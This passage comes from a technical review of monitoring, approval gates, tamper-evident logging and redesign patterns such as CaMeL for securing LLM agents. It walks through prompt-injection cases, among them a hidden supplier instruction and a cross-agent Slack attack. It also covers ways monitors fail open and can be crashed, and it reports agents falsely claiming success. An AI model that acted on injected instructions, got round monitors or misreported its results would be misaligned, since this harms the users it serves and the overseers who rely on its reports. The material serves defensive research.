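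Public bug reports support some of the findings. Khan found 13 reports of such failures in the issue trackers for both versions of LangGraph and for LlamaIndex. Six concerned repeated work after resumption, two concerned cancellation, and five concerned several approval requests pending at once. None of the users in the last group reported that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding, though a user might easily not notice this.

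A LangGraph maintainer acknowledged part of the problem by opening an issue about nodes that have two pending interrupts but run again after a person answers only one. As of July 2026, the issue was still open as an enhancement request. The maintainers had merged a partial fix for nodes with a single interrupt, and in January 2026 they closed three related bugs together. None of these changes makes a pause stop other actions from running in parallel.

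Khan reported a separate LangGraph bug, in which a crash at the wrong moment can make a completed step run again. Several other developers reproduced it on different computers, and contributors have proposed three fixes. Because the bug depends on timing, tests on a developer's laptop may not reveal it.

### SoundGate

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool reaches its commit point, it submits the action to SoundGate and continues only if the answer is "release". For a payment, the submission contains the run's ID, a key such as `pay:invoice-417`, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then makes these checks in order:

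1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same key in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If a reviewer has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

A late thread from a cancelled run therefore can't pay the invoice, and neither can a node that LangGraph restarts after an approval. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. SoundGate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in each of the six frameworks.

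SoundGate holds individual actions, not the whole run. If the company has marked `pay_invoice` as needing no approval, SoundGate will release the payment while the email awaits approval. Giving every consequential action its own gate protects against parallel leaks. Developers can do this in many frameworks too, but SoundGate also covers repeated, cancelled and timed-out actions.

Its guarantees depend on several conditions:

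- **Every side effect has to go through it.** If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool runs unchecked unless network isolation blocks it.
- **Tools have to refuse to act when SoundGate is down.** Otherwise, an outage would remove the protection.
- **Only real reviewers may approve.** SoundGate can require each decision to include a code computed with a secret key, but anyone who steals the key can approve payments.
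- **The application has to report cancellations and timeouts.** SoundGate can't recall a payment that it released just before the deadline.

Some services also carry out one action in several stages. A card payment might first reserve the money and then collect it. SoundGate can hold each stage separately, but if a reviewer approves the first and rejects the second, the reservation remains until someone cancels it.

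SoundGate's checks add little delay. The median check took about 0.05 milliseconds when SoundGate kept its records in memory, and roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when it first saved each decision to disk so that a crash couldn't erase it. In 20 τ-bench retail conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, and the frameworks need no changes. As Khan acknowledges, most of the work in a real company would be finding every tool that has a side effect. Someone also has to keep SoundGate running, since the agent can't pay or email anyone while the service is down.

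Khan checked the decision logic with formal methods, which explore every possible sequence of events or prove properties that hold for all of them. The checks cover a mathematical model of the logic, and Khan used millions of test operations to compare the model with the actual program. Although the program is small, randomised tests had already found a bug that could release the same action twice, and the formal checks found another, in which SoundGate could record an action as both released and rejected.

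### Idempotency keys

SoundGate's second check uses an older idea, the idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The caller attaches a unique key to a request, and the receiving service stores the key. If another request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the action. Payment companies such as Stripe accept these keys.

They matter most when the connection fails after the bank has made the payment but before `pay_invoice` receives confirmation. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes the difficulty as two different states that produce the same observation:

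O(paid) = O(not paid)

When a payment request times out, the agent gets the same message whether or not the bank has paid, so even a better model couldn't tell from it which happened. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, and giving up could leave the supplier unpaid. An idempotency key makes retrying safe in both cases. The alternative is to let the agent check whether the payment exists before it tries again.

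In another preprint, Wang, an independent researcher unconnected with AgentSpec, tested such changes with three families of models. Wang kept the tasks, faults and models the same and changed only the information and protections that the tools offered. Tools designed to handle repeated and outdated requests reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Letting the agent verify the outcome reduced false claims about the result by 27.8 points, although this benefit varied greatly between models. Because the faults were injected, these figures measure how well the protections work when something goes wrong, not how often that happens.

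The choice of key determines what counts as a repeat. Khan describes three options:

- **A name for the action,** such as `pay:invoice-417`. This works well when the business already has a unique number.
- **A hash of the arguments,** which is a short code computed from them. This catches a restarted node, which sends the same arguments again. But if the model retries an email and changes one word, the hash changes and the email goes out twice. Two legitimate payments of the same rent would also look identical unless the arguments included a date or invoice number.
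- **The framework's ID for the tool call.** This works only if the framework keeps the same ID when it runs the call again, which the developer has to test.

A new random key for each attempt gives no protection. Reusing one key for two different payments blocks the second, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.

A tool should pass the key to the payment provider as well as to SoundGate. If the assistant crashes after SoundGate releases a payment but before the request reaches the bank, SoundGate will refuse the retry as a duplicate, and the supplier won't be paid until someone notices. The provider has a record of whether the money moved, so the tool could respond to a duplicate refusal by checking the payment's status with the provider, and alert a person if the provider has no record of the payment.

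### How carefully people review requests

Even if a gate holds every payment for approval, its protection depends on the reviewer's judgment. Khan notes that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and that SoundGate can't improve their decisions.

Paid testers in Anthropic's study let through more than 86% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that human approval can be a weak protection. People reviewing their own company's payments would have to do several times better before approval protected them well.

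Reviewers find it hard to stay careful when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time. Weeks may pass before a mistake has any consequences, and until then careful reviews take time and find nothing. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, however, because they may be reading every request and finding that nearly all of them are fine.

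The most direct remedy is to ask less often. In OpenAI's snapshot of coding actions, reviewing only those that had to leave the sandbox would have cut the number of human decisions by 93%. For the finance assistant, fixed rules could allow small payments to established suppliers without approval, up to a daily total, leaving few enough requests for a person to read.

By default, LangChain's middleware displays the tool's name and its raw arguments in the approval request. For a `pay_invoice` call, a reviewer would see the account number but not that it differs from the one on last month's invoice. Developers can instead supply a function that writes this text, which could look up the supplier's record and put "new bank account" at the top. The function should take such facts from the company's own records, not from the model's explanation.

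A company can measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally adding a fake request that they ought to refuse, such as a payment to an altered account, with the tool disconnected so that an approval does nothing. The share of fakes they reject measures attention much better than the overall approval rate does. If they miss most of the fakes, the company shouldn't count on them to catch a real bad request, and should set a hard limit on what the assistant can pay.

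## Logs that show what the agent did

Suppose the finance assistant has emailed salaries to an outside address, and the company wants to know why. An investigator has to find out what the employee asked for, which call the model proposed, why the monitor allowed it and what the mail server received. The conversation shows only the first two. The rest has to come from the run's trace, with the monitor's decisions added to it.

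### One run as nested spans

Tracing software stores a run as spans. A span records one operation, with its start time, its end time and the ID of the larger operation that contains it. Here is a run in which the monitor works and the assistant doesn't send the email:

```
invoke_agent finance_assistant              09:14:02 to 09:14:11
|- chat gpt-5.4
|     proposed   call_1  read_file("inbox/offer.pdf")
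|- tool_call call_1
|  |- policy_decision    ALLOW   rule read-inbox, version 41
|  |- execute_tool read_file
|        received   /data/inbox/offer.pdf
|        result     success, 14 KB
|- chat gpt-5.4
|     proposed   call_2  send_email(to="x@elsewhere.net", ...)
|- tool_call call_2
|  |- policy_decision    REFUSE  rule outside-email, version 41
|        reason     outside recipient after supplier document
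|        result     refusal message returned to the model
|- chat gpt-5.4
      final answer  summary of the offer
```

The second tool call has no `execute_tool` span because `send_email` never ran. A crashed logger could also leave out the span, so the reader needs the policy decision to tell why it is missing.

Nesting shows which operation started which, but not which data influenced which. To trace a leaked salary back to the payroll file, an investigator also needs the connections that FORGE stores in its event graph.

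For each tool call, the record should contain:

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| IDs of the run, the conversation and the tool call | Which result belongs to which proposal |
| Times of the proposal, decision, start and finish | Whether the action came before or after an approval or a cancellation |
| The user and the original request | Whether anyone asked for the action |
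| Versions of the agent and the model | Whether a recent update caused the problem |
| Arguments as the model proposed them and as the tool received them | Whether something changed the call on the way |
| Verdict, rule, rule version and reason | Why the call ran or didn't |
| Facts that the rule used, such as "has read a supplier's document" | Whether the monitor had the right information |
| The reviewer, the decision and the text on the approval screen | What a person actually agreed to |
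| Result, with the mail server's or bank's own reference number | Whether the side effect happened |

Teams can easily forget to log the rule version. If someone removes an address from the allowlist on Tuesday, an email that the monitor correctly allowed on Monday will look like a mistake to anyone who checks it against the current rules. A hash of the policy file works well as a version number because it changes whenever the file does.

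When a language model judges an action, the log should include more detail, because running the judge again may give a different answer. The record should include the judge's model version, prompt, score and threshold. It should also show whether an action was refused under a rule or because the policy service was down.

### Collecting records without changing the agent

Callbacks are usually the easiest source of logs. When a callback handler raises an exception, LangChain logs it and continues the run. This is less of a problem for logging, since a broken logger shouldn't normally stop the assistant. But the records can then stop without anyone noticing, so an alarm for runs that produce no spans is worthwhile.

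Automatic instrumentation takes even less work. The developer installs a package that patches the framework or the model provider's library when the program starts, and each call then produces a span. An update to the framework or library can stop the patch from working. Automatic instrumentation may also miss tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand where automatic instrumentation doesn't cover them. Without those spans, a company's logs could include every model call the assistant made but omit its payments.

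Operating-system tracing covers code that bypasses the framework. On Linux, tools such as `strace` and the audit system can record a process's system calls, including the programs it starts, the arguments it gives them, the files it opens and the addresses it connects to. eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel, can do the same with less delay. If model-written Python starts `curl`, the trace contains the `curl` command even though the code didn't go through a tool wrapper. An administrator runs the tracing from a separate account, so the agent can't switch it off.

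System call records are hard to interpret on their own. They contain process numbers and file names, but not the employee's request, the tool call ID or the monitor's verdict. The text of an email is usually encrypted by the time it reaches the network connection. There are also many system calls, most of them routine. Starting each run in its own container helps, because every system call from that container then belongs to one run.

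Tracing systems for busy websites often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find slow pages, but a company that keeps 1% of runs will probably have no record of the one in which the assistant leaked the salaries. Policy decisions and side effects should go to a separate log that keeps every entry.

The span for a whole run may also be marked successful even if a tool call such as `pay_invoice` fails, because the assistant can still write an answer as if nothing went wrong. Honeycomb, which sells a service for searching traces, tells developers to pass a failed tool call's error status up to the parent span.

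### What OpenTelemetry defines

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for traces and other monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to spans and their fields, so a company can search the records of a LangGraph agent and a CrewAI agent in the same way. The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` in the example come from these conventions, but `tool_call` and `policy_decision` do not.

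The `execute_tool` span has fields for the tool's name, description and type, and for the call's ID, arguments, result and any error. Only the operation's name is always required, and an error type is required if the operation failed. The arguments and result are opt-in, so a span for a tool that sends email can follow the convention without recording the recipient. The version that OpenTelemetry published before moving the conventions has no field on this span for a policy verdict, a rule version or a reason, so developers have to define their own.

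OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent version and conversation ID. It also has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that generated the response, which may differ when a provider updates a model behind the same name.

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are not stable yet. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name would miss records from newer software. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August and that the conventions still have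 the status "Development".

OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing instrumentation to keep the older field names by default and offer the newest ones through a setting, `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same field. The OpenTelemetry names are still better than ones a company makes up, but developers should record which version each agent uses and translate the fields when they combine the records.

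Under a separate set of conventions for MCP, also in development, the agent passes the trace's ID to the tool server. If both support the conventions, an investigator can follow a `pay_invoice` call from the model's proposal into the accounting department's server. Outside vendors may not share their part of the trace.

### Calls that change on the way

Most traces record the call that the model emitted and the result that came back. Neither proves what ran in between. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, a preprint from October, measured how often the two differ for shell commands. (This Yang didn't write AgentTrust.)

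A shell command passes through several programs before it takes effect. The agent program packs the arguments into a message, a wrapper passes them to the shell, the shell parses them, the operating system hands them to the target program, and that program parses them again. Any of these steps can drop a quotation mark, merge two backslashes or cut off the end of a long command. The quoted folder name `"old invoices"` might arrive as two names, `old` and `invoices`. A monitor that had approved deleting `old invoices` would then have allowed the deletion of two other folders.

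Yang and colleagues collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows over 11 weeks, in 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. They couldn't safely run the commands again, so they kept each agent's way of starting the shell but replaced the receiving program with one that only reported what it received. They then compared the sent and received text using the original program's parser, because texts that look different can mean the same thing. In a check against human labels, comparing the raw text wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 unchanged pairs.

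Of 7,491 calls through Claude Code's Bash tool that carried code, escape sequences or long text, 902 changed on the way, or 12.0%. Two faults caused these changes:

- **Merged backslashes.** Of the calls with a pair of backslashes, 67.0% changed. In 80.7% of the cases where the wrapper merged backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error.
- **Cut commands.** Every call of at least 8,000 characters changed. The cut commands that ran all failed with an error.

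The 12.0% applies to only some of the calls. Counting both agents and both Windows shells, 1,199 of the 47,828 calls changed, about 2.5%. The rate also depends heavily on the work. In sessions from two outside developers on Windows, 7 of 657 comparable calls changed, about 1%.

Linux is much safer if the agent passes the command to the shell as a single argument. None of the 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers changed on Linux. Agents that type commands into a terminal, or rewrite them first, still changed some commands there. Of the 22 MCP tool servers in the study, 10 also changed at least one call. One of them turned a backslash in a web address into a forward slash and reported success.

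The finance assistant's `send_email` is a Python function that receives its arguments as data, so these shell faults wouldn't affect it, though they would affect any tool that builds a shell command from its arguments. A wrapper that replaces the recipient would still affect `send_email`.

### Blaming the model for the path's mistakes

A changed call can mislead the investigator as well as the monitor. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, 13 models each had to commit a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but a faulty way of starting PowerShell broke it. The commit had the intended message in only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 the agent claimed success anyway. Anyone reading the trace would see a correct command followed by a false claim of success, and would probably conclude that the model had made something up.

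Yang and colleagues measured this with failed calls from the working sessions. Two people labelled the causes and agreed on 102 failures, of which 56 came from the path between the model and the program. The researchers then gave the traces to Qwen2.5-72B, using a published method for finding the step that caused a failure. It attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1%) to the model and identified none of the 56 path failures. A variant that read the trace step by step identified 29 of the 56, but also attributed 20 of the 46 other failures to the path, which is hardly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues' own method, which checks what each program received, identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

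Qwen2.5-72B is an old model, and a newer one might recognise some of these faults from the error messages. Yang and colleagues also selected the failures using their own method's verdicts, so 56 of 102 isn't the natural share of path failures. But a better judge would still lack the main evidence, because when backslashes merge silently, the trace contains no sign of it.

So a log should contain both the call the agent proposed and the call that was executed. For the finance assistant, `send_email` can record the recipients it passes to the mail library and the message ID the server returns. For shell commands, operating-system tracing records the arguments each program receives, but not how the program interprets them. Software can compare the two versions after every run and report any difference in meaning.

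A monitor has the same problem, but it has to solve it before the call runs. It can check the call after the last step that can change it, or make sure nothing changes the call after the check. Yang and colleagues' repair tool, INTACT, takes the second approach. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it writes the command to a file and has the shell read the file, so the wrapper never parses the text. If it can't deliver a command unchanged, it refuses to run it. Of 173 benchmark tasks that had failed after a call changed, 137 succeeded with INTACT. Its Claude Code version adds about 4 milliseconds to a call.

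Such a repair replaces the command with a short instruction to read a file. If the agent's permission rules checked that instruction, they would no longer be checking the command itself. INTACT still applies the rules to the original command.

### Append-only and signed logs

The investigator also has to trust that nobody has edited the log. An employee who got the assistant to pay a false invoice would want to delete the record, and so would an attacker who had taken over the agent.

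An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Some storage services enforce this for a fixed period, even against the company's own administrators. Software can also make changes detectable by linking the records in a chain. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a hash function, each entry stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing record 5 changes the hash of record 5 and of every later record. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find where it stops matching the logged hashes.

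The chain alone doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole file, because they can recompute every hash. Deleting the last ten records also leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The logger therefore has to send the latest hash every minute or so to a place the attacker can't reach, such as another company's server. It can also sign the hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm which logger produced it.

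If the checks succeed, they prove that the records haven't changed since the logger signed them or sent the hash elsewhere, but not that the records were true or the log is complete. If a wrapper replaced the proposed recipient after the logger recorded it, the signature protects the wrong address. If the agent sent an email through an unmonitored shell, the log has no record of it. Anyone who steals the signing key can also sign false records from then on, so the agent's process shouldn't hold the key. A gateway or a separate logging service should write and sign the records.

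Tallam traces the case for such logs to the classic computer security principle that a system which can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. In Tallam's design for governing agents, every decision produces a tamper-evident record, and an auditor should be able to narrow down what could have happened even if some records are missing. Tallam reports that tampering was detectable in tests of a small reference implementation, but hasn't yet tested the full design with a live agent.

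If the logger writes only after a payment, a crash before it writes the entry leaves no record of the payment. The monitor can instead save its decision before it releases the call and add the result afterwards. If an entry has a decision but no result, the investigator should check with the bank whether the payment went through. If the log is down, `pay_invoice` should wait until the monitor can write to it again.

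### Full records and privacy

A complete log of the finance assistant would contain supplier contracts, bank details and, after the wrong `read_file` call, everyone's salary. Engineers often have access to logs for debugging, so such a log could expose the payroll file to more people than the agent did.

OpenTelemetry therefore advises against recording instructions, messages or model outputs by default. Developers can instead choose to put the content directly in the spans, which suits test environments, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option for production systems with sensitive or bulky data. Storing the content separately allows different permissions, so an engineer can read the timings while only an investigator can open the email. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet settled on a standard format for the reference.

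Redaction removes sensitive text before the logger stores it. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for a hook that can edit the messages at this point. Pattern matching works well for card numbers but badly for a paragraph describing someone's illness. Redaction can also remove evidence. If the logger replaces every account number with "[ACCOUNT]", nobody can later check whether the assistant paid the right account.

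Hashing keeps part of that evidence. The logger stores a hash of the account number, and an investigator who suspects a particular account can hash its number and look for a match. An attacker can do the same with every plausible salary, or with the email addresses of a company's staff, because there are few enough to try them all. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Even then, equal values produce equal hashes, so anyone with the log can tell that two payments went to the same account. And if the investigator has no suspect, the hash of a thief's address is of little use.

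Append-only storage makes privacy harder, because data-protection law may require a company to delete personal data that the log is designed to keep permanently. Storing the content separately from the log helps. If an agent sends an email, for example, the permanent log records the tool name, verdict, rule version and a keyed hash of the email, while the email is kept in a store that allows deletion. The company can then delete the email without breaking the log's hash chain. Encrypting each person's content with a separate key and later destroying that key has much the same effect.

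### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes logging a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12(1), in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 12(2), which activeMind.legal's *Article 12* reproduces, requires logs that help with three tasks:

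- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- monitoring the system after it has gone on the market
- monitoring the system's operation, which Article 26(5) requires of the organisations that use it

These paragraphs set purposes for logging without specifying a format or mentioning tool calls, policy verdicts or signatures. An agent's developer could reasonably argue that identifying a risky situation requires a record of each consequential call and the monitor's decision, but that is an interpretation of the law.

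Article 12(3) adds a list of minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, for remote biometric identification systems (point 1(a) of Annex III). *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company Bauer Group, wrongly presents the list as a minimum for every high-risk system. It also gives the retention period under Article 26(6), which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months.

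These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, took effect on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
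| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

An assistant that summarises documents and pays approved invoices probably isn't high-risk under these categories. If the company also let it assess individual customers' creditworthiness, it might well be high-risk. The developer would then need to know which runs involved credit decisions, and that is easier to record from the start than to work out from old traces.

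## What a retrofit costs, and when to redesign

Suppose the finance assistant makes 40 tool calls, one at a time, while it reconciles a month of invoices. Thirty only read data, and ten have side effects. If each model reply takes three seconds and each tool call takes one second, the run lasts 160 seconds without a monitor.

### A delay budget for 40 calls

Fixed rules add little time to a run. AgentSpec took 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions for the code agent, so 40 checks would add about a tenth of a second. Tallam reports single-digit microseconds per decision for the core of a policy engine, so the same 40 checks would add less than half a millisecond.

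A judge is far slower. *Shall We Approve?* measured a median approval time of 3.2 seconds. At that speed, 40 verdicts add 128 seconds and make the run 80% longer. The real total would probably be higher, because a few very slow verdicts pull the average above the median.

Developers can shorten the wait in several ways:

| Arrangement | Delay added to the run |
|---|---|
| A rule on every call | 0.1 seconds |
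| A judge before every call | 128 seconds |
| A judge that runs alongside the 30 reads, and before the 10 side effects | 98 seconds |
| The same, but the agent also continues past each read while the judge works | 32 seconds |
| Rules first, with a judge before only 3 calls | 10 seconds |

Running the judge and the tool in parallel saves only the shorter of their two times, which here is one second per read. Letting the agent continue before the verdict on a read arrives saves more, because the judge can finish while the model writes its next reply. The agent then waits for the judge only before an action with side effects. These figures are calculated from the assumed times, not measured with a parallel judge.

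If the framework runs a read before the judge has finished and the judge then blocks it, the framework has to discard the result and restore the conversation from before the read. Some reads also have side effects. For example, a request for a web page can send salaries to an attacker's server in the address before the judge has finished. A developer should therefore run the judge in parallel only with tools that can't send data out, such as a read from a local folder.

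Applying rules first saves the most and avoids this risk. In OpenAI's snapshot of coding actions, about 7% needed to leave the sandbox and so went to the judge, which would be about three calls out of 40. The finance assistant's share could be higher because a quarter of its calls have side effects.

A monitor can also slow an agent by making its tool calls run one at a time. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) reports a test of this in a runtime of the same name, using five small file, Git and network operations. The median time was 14.1 milliseconds when harmless calls could overlap and 26.0 milliseconds when they ran one by one. With slow tools, the delay could be seconds. A monitor that counts payments needs to lock its counter during the check, but not for the whole time the tool runs.

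Judges also cost money. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the judge reads the whole conversation each time, it reads 820,000 tokens over 40 steps. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but sending the judge only the user's request and the tool calls saves more.

### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor that isn't working fails closed if it refuses calls and fails open if it lets them through. Metis does both, in different places. In its bypass mode, which skips most permission prompts, a classifier can check calls that have passed the fixed safety checks. If the classifier returns an error, the call goes ahead. Yu documents this as deliberate, because the user has chosen to bypass the prompts.

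A companion program lets the agent use the mouse and keyboard. Before each input, the program checks which application is in front, since a click that is harmless in a calculator may be harmful in a banking window. If the check fails, the program refuses the input. But it reuses each result for up to 250 milliseconds, so a window that appears in that time could receive a click meant for another application.

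Failing open is risky even when harmful calls are rare, because an attacker may be able to choose when the monitor fails. If a malformed document can crash the monitor, the attacker can send one and then get an unchecked payment. An accidental outage is less dangerous. If the policy service is down for an hour and the assistant makes 20 payments, they are probably all legitimate.

Failing closed works only if someone notices the failure. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a scheduled job in which an agent writes a daily digest with nobody present to approve anything. The host decides in advance which tools the agent may use, and the agent must end its answer with a line in a fixed format. If the line is missing, the job reports a failure, and the scheduler can retry or alert someone. An unattended payment run needs a similar signal, or a broken monitor could leave suppliers unpaid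 for days.

### Record, warn, then block

A company can introduce a monitor in three steps, and each needs different evidence before the next begins.

In the **record-only** step, the monitor logs its verdicts but stops nothing. The most important thing to measure is coverage, so for a few weeks the company compares the monitor's log with the bank's list of payments and the mail server's list of messages. A payment with no matching verdict got around the monitor, and better rules won't fix that. The company should also measure delays and false alarms, as it would when testing a judge. Because the monitor doesn't stop payments yet, the bank should enforce a daily limit from the start.

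In the **warn** stage, the monitor tells the employee about a suspicious call but still lets it run. This suits actions that people can undo, such as changing a draft, but a payment needs an approval gate. The company measures how many warnings employees consider correct and how often they act on them. If employees ignore nearly all the warnings, the rules need more work. Sending the warnings to the model too would change its behaviour, so the trial would no longer measure ordinary work.

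**Block.** Before this step, the company needs a low rate of false alarms, because even a small rate adds up over a run. If the monitor wrongly refuses a share f of harmless calls, and a run has n of them, then

share of runs with at least one false refusal = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 40 harmless calls per run and auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 15% of runs would contain a false refusal. With AgentMonitor's 9% rate, 98% would. To keep the share under 5%, the false-alarm rate f has to be below about 0.13%. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false alarms in N harmless calls, its true rate is probably below 3/N. To show that f is low enough, the company would need about 2,300 harmless calls without a false alarm, or roughly 60 runs. The calculation treats calls as independent, though in practice false alarms often cluster.

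The acceptable rate depends on how much a refusal disrupts the work. A coding agent usually tries another approach, while a refused payment may wait until Monday. The company can turn on blocking for one tool first and compare the share of tasks completed before and after. It should also repeat the forbidden-call test with the policy service switched off. New rules should start at the recording step, even if the monitor has been blocking calls for months.

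### The four kinds of retrofit

| | Coverage | Context available | Delay with fixed rules | Upkeep | Effort to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process hooks | Calls that the framework passes to the hook | The conversation, arguments and earlier steps | A few milliseconds at most | Low, but each update needs a test | Low: a few lines per agent |
| Patches | Calls through the patched function, in the same process | Full in the agent loop, little in a library | A few milliseconds at most | High: an update can silently disconnect the check | Medium: someone has to study the framework's code |
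| Gateways | Traffic that the network forces through them, from any framework | The conversation at a model-API proxy, often only the call at an MCP gateway | A network hop as well as the check | High: a service to run, update and protect | High: credentials, tools and routes have to move |
| Operating-system limits | Every program in the container | Files, programs and connections, but not their purpose | Usually too small to notice | Medium: lists of permitted files and addresses | Medium: someone has to find out what the agent needs |

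Hooks and patches have the most context but are the easiest to bypass. Operating-system limits are the reverse. A hook may be enough for an agent with a few fixed tools, but an agent that runs arbitrary code also needs operating-system limits.

### The case for redesign

All four retrofits act on calls the model has already chosen. By then, the supplier's hidden instruction may have influenced the choice, and the monitor has to detect the harm in whatever form it takes. Advocates of redesign want to stop untrusted text from determining the agent's actions.

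Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put this as a principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They propose six designs that limit what an agent can do:

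| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several preset actions and never receives the results | Choose a preset action, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
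| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Get the attacker's own file misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second reads it but has no tools | Distort what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools | Distort the data that the program handles |
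| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model processes the results | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

In the original attack, the second pattern would have the finance assistant commit to one `read_file` call and a summary. The hidden instruction could still make the summary misleading, but it couldn't add a step that sends an email.

The plan has to be narrow for this to work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands for finding and moving files. A hidden instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. If the plan includes a reply to the attacker, the attacker's text may also get the assistant to hide confidential data in the reply, encoded in non-printing characters.

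The patterns also limit what an agent can do. A database agent that never shows query results to its model can't check whether they answer the question, or use them to improve the query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such losses across ten case studies, but they reason about usefulness and security without measuring either.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is the best-known system built on the code-then-execute pattern. If an employee asks the finance assistant to email Maria a summary of an offer, a planning model might write this:

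```python
offer = read_file("inbox/offer.pdf")
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarise this offer.", offer)
send_email(to="maria@example.com", body=summary)
```

The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but never the document. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the document and writes the summary. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and stores each value with tags, called capabilities, that record details such as where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the policies are Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool. For example, a policy might block payroll data from being sent to anyone outside the payroll department.

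The hidden instruction can change the value of `summary`, but not the program. If the program contains a branch, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it", the document can still influence which branch runs, so the planning model has to write such branches carefully.

#### Attacks that cross between agents

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one coordinated the work, one read a database, and one sent messages. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and placed in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

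The first two agents behaved correctly. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which splits each request from one agent to another into a trusted instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The messaging agent's planner therefore receives only the instruction to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient.

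#### Security and lost tasks

They then divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL had crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example.

Most of the improvement came from two older models. With CaMeL, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 started at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at zero. Newer models can still benefit from CaMeL because its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The benchmark's attacks are ready-made, but Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested.

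On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional work divided among several agents, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Better models seem to be better at writing a program before seeing the data, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

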